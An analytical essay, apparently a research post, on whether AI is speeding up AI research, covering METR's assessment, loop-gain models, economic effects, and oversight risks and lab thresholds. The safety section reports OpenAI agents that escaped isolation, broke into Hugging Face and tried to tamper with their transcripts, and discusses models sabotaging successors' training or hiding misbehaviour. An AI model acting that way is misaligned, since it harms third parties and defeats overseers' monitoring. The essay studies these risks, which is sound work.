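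Benchmarks could overstate or understate acceleration. If Anthropic began tuning its models harder to the tests, its scores would rise faster than its models' real abilities. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves less room to tell strong models apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure as they improve fast. People write new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and dprkay suggests that this could make the index follow straight lines even when the underlying progress is curved, which would hide some acceleration.

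METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models should be able to complete, based on their ECI scores, with the length OpenAI and Google measured in their own daily work. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as those Google measured.

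That gap concerns the level of ability, and a model can be much worse at messy work while still improving at it twice as fast as before. Naam's evidence is more relevant because it concerns growth. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the projections implied. OpenAI's experience may not apply to Anthropic, but it is a reason to expect that a doubling on benchmarks reflects less than a doubling in the abilities that speed up research.

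Together, the rival explanations make an acceleration factor between 1.4 and 2 more believable than METR's upper figure of 3. None of them is a good reason to think there has been no acceleration.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, argues that a doubling is compatible with staff reports of a twelvefold uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from progress to labour in three steps.

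Cotra begins by assuming that all of the acceleration came from better software, since growth in training compute didn't speed up. Capability depends on effective compute, so progress comes partly from algorithms and partly from chips. If each used to contribute half, then for total progress to go from 1 to 2 while chips still contribute 0.5, the contribution from algorithms has to triple from 0.5 to 1.5. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, a 2.5-fold increase is enough. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

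The next assumption is that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Multiplying labour by some factor then speeds up algorithmic progress only by the square root of that factor. To make progress two to three times as fast, AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9. This result is very sensitive to the assumption, as the table shows.

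| How labour and experiments combine | Uplift needed for 2× algorithmic progress | For 2.5× | For 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 1, equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Elasticity 1, labour weight of one third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Elasticity 2.58, equal weights | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

If experiments limited research as strictly as in the last row, no amount of extra labour could have doubled algorithmic progress. So if METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, either the elasticity is higher or AI has also made each experiment more useful.

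Cotra's third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Since Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. She estimates that the uplift needed after several months of faster progress is around 10, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

The earlier calibration of the loop gain provides a check on this. It assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubles, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and so must effort. After five months, effort must be about 3.2 times what it would have been without AI. On Cotra's second assumption, the labour uplift needed is the square of that, or 10. If the pace tripled instead, the uplift needed would be 56.

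Her figure is therefore near the low end of what her own assumptions imply. Those assumptions are also hard to reconcile with AI having caused the acceleration from the start. Sustaining even a doubled rate of algorithmic progress for a full year would require a 36-fold uplift, three times what Anthropic's staff report. The numbers would be lower if effort had been growing more slowly before, but they support METR's view that other factors caused much of the acceleration in late 2025.

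Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to everyone at the company living through ten days for each day outside. She stresses that this differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched it.

She notes that the result "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12 from staff polls, but the match is weaker than it looks. In METR's survey, people's answers about speed were about 1.5 to 2 times their answers about value, and a similar correction would cut the 12 to 6–8. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026 was only about 2.5. Uplift could have risen fourfold by October, but it is at least as likely that one of these estimates is badly wrong.

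### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra next argues that the uplift won't stay at 10, because better models will speed researchers up further. She writes that if this compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". "Naive" is a fair label, since the extrapolation extends a trend from one company and about twelve months of data far beyond the range anyone has observed.

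Mowshowitz broadly accepts the argument and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, or the results could matter less than people expect. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from different Anthropic data and gets a slower schedule, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly near-full automation by the end of that year.

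Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect a slower course. But METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), saw nothing obvious that would stop the pace from rising further in the coming year. This is some evidence against a slowdown, because METR had seen much more than any other outsider, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. dprkay mentions two inputs that can't keep growing at their current rate for long. Spending on AI per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, and reinforcement learning may already use too much of training compute for its share to double again.

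Sceptics of rapid acceleration have also forecast poorly. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. dprkay now suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of the year and reached 2 times only recently. If that is right, progress is still speeding up, as it would in the early stages of compounding.

### A doubled pace with a loop gain below one

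Cotra's extrapolation needs more than a fast pace. It needs a loop gain above one, and METR's estimate doesn't require that.

With steady growth, the loop gain equals the share of current progress that comes from feedback, and growth in training compute counts as an outside input. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then feedback contributes 0.8 out of 2, for a loop gain of 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.18 if the new pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 0.53 if it is 3 times.

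The staff polls give a similar loop gain. On METR's chart, the AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, so it would have gained about 17 points between March and October, while the reported uplift tripled. If AECI points are about the same size as ECI points, this implies a loop gain of 0.42 under the earlier calibration. The polls are too imprecise for this agreement to be strong evidence, and allowing for experimental compute would roughly halve the figure. Still, the polls would imply a gain above one only if the newest model were less than about 7 points ahead of Mythos Preview.

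These figures could be too low. AI probably gave some help before October 2025, so the earlier pace isn't a baseline free of AI's effects. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the pace has settled. A loop with a gain of 1.2 would also reach a doubled pace as it accelerated, and a single measurement can't show whether the pace is still rising.

Several generations of models could. In the next table, a new model appears every six months. Outside inputs add 7.5 points to the AECI per generation, close to Anthropic's earlier rate, and feedback adds the previous generation's rise multiplied by the loop gain.

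| Case | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually large model | 7.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| New training method that doubles the pace | 7.5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Loop gain of 0.5 | 7.5 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Loop gain of 1.2 | 7.5 | 17 | 27 | 40 |

In the second generation of models, the effect of a loop gain of 1.2 is hard to distinguish from that of a better training method. By the fourth generation, the difference is obvious even with noisy scores. The comparison works only if models are not yet close to the maximum test scores and outside inputs grow at a steady rate, so a laboratory would also need to record the training compute, experimental compute and research staff behind each model.

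Scores alone would not distinguish a loop gain of 0.5 from a better training method, because progress settles at about 15 points per generation in both cases. To distinguish them, a laboratory would have to vary its researchers' use of AI. It could give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others, then ask managers who don't know which teams had it early to judge the value of each team's work. Researchers might accept a short delay more readily than METR's developers accepted working without AI. The experiment would measure how strongly research effort responds to a better model, which is the most uncertain of the three quantities in the loop gain and is now estimated mainly from self-reports.

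## Economic effects of a loop that people still direct

A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast affects its customers and competitors even if its loop gain is well below one. The economic effects depend on how fast capability and output rise. Human approval of each step matters only indirectly, if it makes progress slower, more expensive or more reliable. Suppose two laboratories release equally good models on the same day at the same price, but only the first had people approve its large training runs. A bank would get the same work from either model, and a rival would lose the same customers.

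A loop that people still direct will have a large economic effect only if AI speeds up AI research, the faster research makes models more useful, and businesses adopt those models and get more done. The evidence from Anthropic supports the speed-up in research, but whether it makes models more useful is more doubtful. A laboratory's models could improve their programming scores twice as fast without getting any better at settling insurance claims. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on most of the economy.

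### How revenue buys further progress

A better model also attracts customers, whose payments buy chips, data and staff that help produce a better successor. This loop would exist even if people did all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues add it to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In their extended model, progress accelerates by itself when

gain through research + gain from buying training compute and data + gain from buying research compute > 1

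The gain through research is the loop gain from the earlier sections. The second term is how strongly revenue responds to capability, multiplied by how strongly capability responds to training compute and data. The third term starts with the same response of revenue, but covers money spent on experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms and then a better model. The formula assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to revenue.

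Suppose a model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the gain through research is 0.4, as METR's assessment roughly implies, that improvement eventually adds another 0.4 points. Suppose the better model also raises revenue by 4%, and the laboratory buys 4% more of every kind of compute. With the earlier slope of 6.5, the extra training compute adds 0.26 points. If compute makes up half of research effort and the return to research is 1, the extra research compute makes algorithms 2% more efficient, which adds 0.13 points. Leaving data aside, the original one-point improvement leads to a further 0.79 points in total.

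The total is still below one, but it multiplies steady progress by 4.8, compared with 1.7 for the research loop alone. It would exceed one if each extra point raised revenue by a little over 6%.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of the real response. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). It reached about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*). The table assumes that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, rose by a steady 29 points a year and that better models caused all the growth in revenue. The last column applies the result to the worked example.

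| Period in 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Growth per month | Growth per AECI point | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | $9bn to $47bn | 39% | 14% | 1.7 |
| June to September | $47bn to $71bn | 11% | 4.3% | 0.8 |
| October | $71bn to $81bn | 14% | 5.5% | 0.9 |

The 1.7 is not good evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If revenue depended only on capability, its response to each point should not have fallen by two-thirds within a few months. Patience credits much of the early surge to business adoption, which can continue for a while without a better model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, attributes the slower third quarter partly to customer complaints about several Claude models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI. Revenue therefore depends on how a model compares with its rivals as well as how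 good it is.

The assumption that more revenue buys proportionally more compute is also too generous. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd observed in spring 2026 that compute prices had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually. If chip prices rise by 30%, a laboratory whose budget also rises by 30% can buy no more chips than before. One company can get more chips by outbidding the others, but together they can buy only what the chip factories produce. New factories and data centres take years to build, so the industry's economic loop is much slower than a single company's.

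### Spending money that customers have not paid yet

A company can still buy compute quickly if it is willing to pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. That was 29% of its $17 billion in revenue, and it took the company from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss. Some of those chips presumably served customers, so they would have contributed to the next model only through the revenue they earned.

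Investors can pay for compute even before a better model has earned anything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest a version of the loop that uses a laboratory's whole budget instead of its revenue. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the part due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's current run-rate revenue.

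Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that capital spending by five companies that build data centres (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) will exceed $800 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. That would exceed their combined cash flow from operations for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders.

This speeds up the loop while investors are confident, but it can also reverse the loop. If revenue stops growing, a laboratory still owes money for the chips it ordered when it expected growth to continue. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, notes that Anthropic warns in its filing of a possible sharp slowdown.

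### A fast-growing company in a slow-moving economy

The same equations can describe a company's revenue or a country's GDP, but the two differ greatly in scale. Anthropic's $81 billion in revenue is about 0.24% of US GDP, so even another doubling would be hard to see in the national accounts. Much of that revenue may also be money that customers would otherwise have spent on other software or a rival's models.

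In a survey by Yotzov and others (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI keeps rising by about 17 points a year, that is about 0.016% more output for each point. If we use this as a rough figure for the national loop, in place of the 4% in the worked example, the economic terms add less than 0.002 to the total gain, compared with 0.39 for the company. Anthropic could therefore have a strong revenue loop even if the national loop is very weak.

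Adding companies' revenues together can also make growth seem to accelerate when no company has sped up. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, which starts with a tenth of the combined revenue, grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

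Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing faster than OpenAI once it had caught up. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), but much of that growth came before June. From late May to the end of October, run-rate revenue grew about 3.7-fold on an annualized basis, close to OpenAI's earlier rate. That is still very fast, but it doesn't suggest that the doubled pace of model progress has doubled sales growth.

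### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues explain how AI research could accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. They distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. A model that keeps finding faster training code can help build a successor that finds still faster code, even if neither gets better at running a warehouse or calming an angry customer.

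AI is likely to improve first at narrow tasks because a program can score the results, as in the small research loops. Skills such as marketing are harder to improve this way because nobody can quickly find out which of a thousand plans would have worked. Laboratories may also lack the data to teach a model these skills.

Each improvement in algorithms may then add less and less to broad capability. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes a model 10% more useful to businesses, the second 5% and the third 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the model never becomes more than about 21% more useful, even though the laboratory would report faster and faster algorithmic progress the whole time.

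Amdahl's law also limits how much an economy can save if AI is good at only a narrow set of tasks. If tasks whose results a program can score make up 5% of a country's costs, doing them for free saves only 5%, although people might respond by buying much more software.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two kinds is simpler than reality. Software and mathematics are valuable in themselves. More efficient algorithms can also make a model cheaper to run, which helps every customer who already has a use for it. And an AI that is good only at optimisation might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

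These replies show that some of the benefit will probably spread, but not how much or how soon. Revenue is useful evidence, since customers have little reason to keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. But a company that sells mainly to programmers can earn a great deal from a narrow capability, so the growth of coding agents does not establish how widely the benefit will spread.

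### What surveys and national accounts show

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Coding agents barely existed for most of that period, so the answers are weak evidence about the newest models. Executives may also miss small gains, especially if employees who finish early with AI don't take on more work. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They expected only 0.8% more output, which implies about 0.6% less employment.

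Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the national data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI developers already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on productivity and the labour market appear small so far.

More activity doesn't necessarily mean more output. Anthropic reports that GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, received about a billion commits, or saved sets of code changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. If the average commit had kept its value, software output would have risen about fourteenfold. The productivity figures show no sign of a change on that scale.

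Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one economist's more optimistic argument that businesses are entering a "harvest phase", after US productivity growth doubled in 2025. On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money reorganising their work around a new technology, with little benefit, and the gains come later.

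Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, which undermines the claim that earlier investment in AI is already raising productivity. Their view is still consistent with the J-curve, which predicts disappointing figures at first. A better test would be whether productivity rises faster at firms that reorganised around AI early than at similar firms that did not.

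GDP also leaves out some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than developers earn from them.

The investment boom is easier to see, but it reflects spending on building AI, not the benefit of using it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the boom's effects with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP, so the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

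Furman leaves productivity gains out of the simulation and calls the visible signs of them "debatable and not large". He also finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The simulation suggests that one reason is strong demand from the AI boom, which pushes up interest rates and discourages investment in areas such as housing. If the boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman's results come from a single model, but they are a good reason not to treat a large investment boom as proof that AI has made the economy more productive.

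### What a doubled pace means for competitors, buyers and workers

The change would affect competitors first. Suppose a leading laboratory and a follower both improve by 15 ECI points a year, and the follower is six months, or 7.5 points, behind. If both double their pace, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap is now 15 points, so customers have a stronger reason to choose the leader. If only the leader doubles its pace, the gap after a year is 22.5 points, and the follower needs another 18 months at its unchanged pace to reach the level the leader has attained by then.

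Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power between companies or countries. The leader could also widen the gap by using its revenue to buy more compute. But followers can hire the leader's staff and copy methods that already work. Anthropic's weaker third quarter also suggests that a company can lose ground quickly when customers prefer a rival's model.

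Fear of falling behind gives laboratories a strong reason to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. People could stay in charge of every project under that plan and still face great pressure to decide faster.

Buyers would get better models sooner, but many can't adopt them as fast as they improve. A hospital may need nine months to test a model, check its security and train staff. If the best models improve by 15 points a year, the hospital's model will be about 11 points behind them when staff start using it, and at 30 points a year it will be over 22 points behind. The faster pace still gives the hospital a better model, but also more reason to avoid long contracts and software built around one model's weaknesses.

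The harm to workers depends heavily on how fast AI eliminates jobs. Suppose AI eliminates 20% of the jobs in an occupation, and 3% of the workers retire or leave each year anyway. Over ten years, employers cut 2% of the jobs a year and can avoid layoffs by hiring fewer people. Over five years, they cut 4% a year, so they have to lay people off even if they stop hiring. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the "China shock", the rapid rise in Chinese imports that some economists think hurt American workers more because it happened so fast.

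In the slower case, the people who lose out are mostly those who would otherwise have been hired. This fits the evidence Carollo and colleagues describe of some effects on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Doubling the pace of model improvement wouldn't necessarily double the pace of job losses, because employers also need time to reorganise.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

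Anthropic forecasts three possible futures. In one, progress stalls but businesses keep adopting today's models, so a company with 100 employees could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but expects major changes even then. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and the hard part of cyber defence is now fixing the flaws fast enough.

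In the scenario Anthropic considers most likely, laboratories automate much of AI development and keep getting more efficient, while people still set research directions and judge results. A company with 100 employees could then do the work of one with 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic expects this to transform office work and government services, but also to let governments watch whole populations and let propagandists tailor manipulation to each person.

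Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of what people would still do. Each employee would have to do the work of 100 to 1,000 people. Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, a 100-fold gain is possible only if the human steps made up at most 1% of the original work, and a 1,000-fold gain only if they made up at most 0.1%. But Anthropic puts direction-setting alone at a single-digit percentage of AI research. A company with more routine work might do better, but Anthropic offers no measurement that supports a multiplier in the hundreds.

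A company also needs customers for the extra work. If an accounting firm can do a hundred times as many audits, its clients won't want that many. The firm will probably cut its prices, its staff or both, and the economy will gain cheaper audits and people free to do other jobs. The gain could be large, but it would be much less than a hundredfold increase in output.

In the third scenario, AI systems build their own successors, and computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods set the pace of AI development. People mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic expects such systems to transform other sciences too, but it expects some delays outside the laboratory to remain. Learning the effects of taking a drug for decades would still take decades, and a country would still hold elections on the dates its constitution sets.

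## Safety consequences and the thresholds companies have set

Keeping people in the research loop doesn't by itself make the loop safe. They may have too little time to test each model, approve work they haven't properly checked, or pass one model's flaws on to the next. This can happen even when the loop gain is well below one and people still choose every project.

### Less time to test each model

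Suppose a safety team needs eight weeks to test a new model, and a new model arrives every 26 weeks. The team has 18 weeks left to fix the problems it found and write harder tests. If models arrive twice as often, it has only five weeks. The laboratory could keep the old schedule and accept a bigger improvement with each model, but its tests would be more likely to miss a dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

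Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated because they are now too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace developers' ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and build and test protections. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the Institute says progress has already outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. One reason is that risks now appear during development, before pre-release tests.

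Protections outside the laboratory also take time. GovAI's September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, contrasts cyber attacks with biological ones. Software can be used to defend against cyber attacks, so AI may speed up both attack and defense. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

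This risk depends only on the pace of progress. It would be just as serious if the whole speed-up came from hiring more researchers.

### Approval without checking

The next risk is that a larger volume of work leaves people less time to review each change. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day reviewing 12 code changes, or 20 minutes on each. If agents produce eight times as many changes and the engineer still approves them all in four hours, each gets two and a half minutes. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that a person approved every change.

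The number of missed flaws can rise much faster than the number of changes. If one change in 1,000 has a serious flaw and careful review catches 90% of these flaws, a company making 1,000 changes a month misses about one flaw every ten months. If it makes 8,000 changes a month and hurried review catches only half, it misses four a month, or 40 times as many.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight, because agents produce more work to check and each decision matters more when a single new model is a bigger advance. It can also reduce the oversight available, because researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a company may employ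 fewer researchers.

According to Anthropic figures cited by GovAI, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Some of that work may have needed little checking, so the figures don't mean that people approved a quarter of the work blindly. But a company can't keep its old standard of review for work that people supervise only at a high level.

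Automation can also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who spend less time coding can spend more time on oversight. Agents also leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. But a company may use the saved time for more capabilities research instead, and logs are useful only if agents can't alter them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI notes that they also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

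### Flaws that pass to the next model

Because models now help train and test their successors, a flaw in one can affect the next. The AI Security Institute observes that each generation shapes the next more as AI does more of the work. In the worst case, a model with harmful goals could sabotage its successor's training. Anthropic's policy describes systems that could manipulate both their successors' training and the evidence about safety.

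Ordinary mistakes can also spread this way. Suppose a model that grades training answers rewards a confident bluff 2% of the time. Each successor learns from the previous model's grades, becomes the next grader and makes the same mistake 1.3 times as often. After five generations, the error rate is 7.4%. If people check a sample of the grades in each generation and remove half of the bias, the rate falls to about 0.2%.

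These invented numbers illustrate that a flaw has something like a loop gain of its own. The flaw's gain can be above one while the loop gain for capability is below one, because the two depend on different things. Human checks lower the flaw's gain only if they are independent of the model. A reviewer who relies on the model's summary of its grading may approve the same mistake in every generation.

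### What people in the loop can still do

The main safety argument for a partly human loop is that people can stop it. If a company's agents need people to choose research directions and approve large training runs, the research will stall when those people stop. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the July incident shows that a company can interrupt important work. But when OpenAI later restricted its Astra model, researchers moved many of the chips to other models, so stopping one project doesn't necessarily slow the rest of the laboratory.

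Somebody also has to notice the problem and accept the consequences of stopping. A laboratory that expects a rival to overtake it has a strong reason to treat an ambiguous warning as a false alarm. People in the loop therefore protect better against an obvious failure, such as agents breaking into another company's computers, than against a flaw that slowly spreads through training data.

AI-driven research can also speed up safety work. Anthropic's agents have already beaten experienced researchers' proposals on several well-defined alignment problems. The important measure is how much safety research gets done before a dangerous capability arrives. If capabilities research becomes twice as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, a capability that was two years away arrives after one year, and researchers will have done 75% of the safety work they would have done in the original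 two years. If safety research becomes 2.5 times as fast, they will have done 125%.

Safety is harder to measure, which Chan and colleagues give as a reason to expect the less favourable case. A model that hides its misbehaviour may even look safer than one that doesn't. Safety work may well keep up on problems with reliable tests, but some problems appear only after months of use, and AI can do little to shorten that time.

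A research loop that includes people is probably considerably safer than a fully automated one running at the same speed. People help much less with the shortage of time than with the other two risks, and they protect less against those two if the company counts approvals without measuring how well people check.

### Autonomy and speed as warning signs

Companies have tried to define in advance when AI research becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protections. An autonomy threshold depends on what AI could do without people. It is fairly easy to understand and marks the point at which a company could lose its ability to stop the research by withholding human labour. But the pace of research could double or triple long before AI reaches that threshold.

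A threshold based on speed can give a warning while people still direct the work. It is harder to apply because the company needs to know how fast progress was before, how fast it is now and how much of the difference AI caused. The measurements are noisy and arrive late. A speed threshold can also miss a laboratory where AI does nearly all the work but progress is no faster than before.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in either of two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is that AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

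To count as dramatic, progress in overall capability must be at least twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even further. A doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen also counts.

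Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a doubled pace has to deliver 81-fold in one year. If compute only triples in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. A laboratory can therefore double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

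The July revision also made clear that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, even when sources of progress other than AI weaken. Suppose growth in computing power slows enough to halve the pace, but AI assistance doubles it again. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the overall pace hasn't changed, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic argues that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable for predicting an explosion. But agents could be doing most of the research in this example, and the threshold would give no warning of the resulting risks of nominal approval and inherited flaws.

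The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At METR's estimated pace for Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, a generation would take about ten weeks.

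| Threshold | What meets it | Could a partly human loop meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | AI able to do the work of all research staff | Only if people stayed when the company no longer needed them |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Twice the earlier sustained pace, plausibly because of AI | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of a skilled engineering assistant for everyone | Yes, and GPT-6.2 Astra has reached this level |
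| OpenAI, Critical by ability | A superhuman AI research scientist | Only if people stayed when the company no longer needed them |
| OpenAI, Critical by speed | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Possibly, but with very little human work left |

In Cotra's simple model, doubling the pace of progress takes about a ninefold increase in research labour, and quintupling it takes about an 81-fold increase. Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, people could still be doing up to 11% of the original work in the first case, but only about 1% in the second. A loop that still includes some human work would therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold first, then Anthropic's acceleration threshold, and might never reach OpenAI's Critical threshold.

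### What happens after a threshold is crossed

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security at High. At Critical, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic once had a similar rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

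Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and outside reviews of its risk reports. When a report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see the private version.

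The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain competitive situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when all its relevant competitors have strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Neither applies if a close rival has weak protections, which is probably when the pressure to rush is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

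### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. Besides objecting to the weak staff survey, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which could also contribute to catastrophic risk. Evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do all the research was therefore not enough to show that the risk was very low.

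METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It was reassured in part by its own tests of the model and the lack of public signs that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. METR kept its criticism in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

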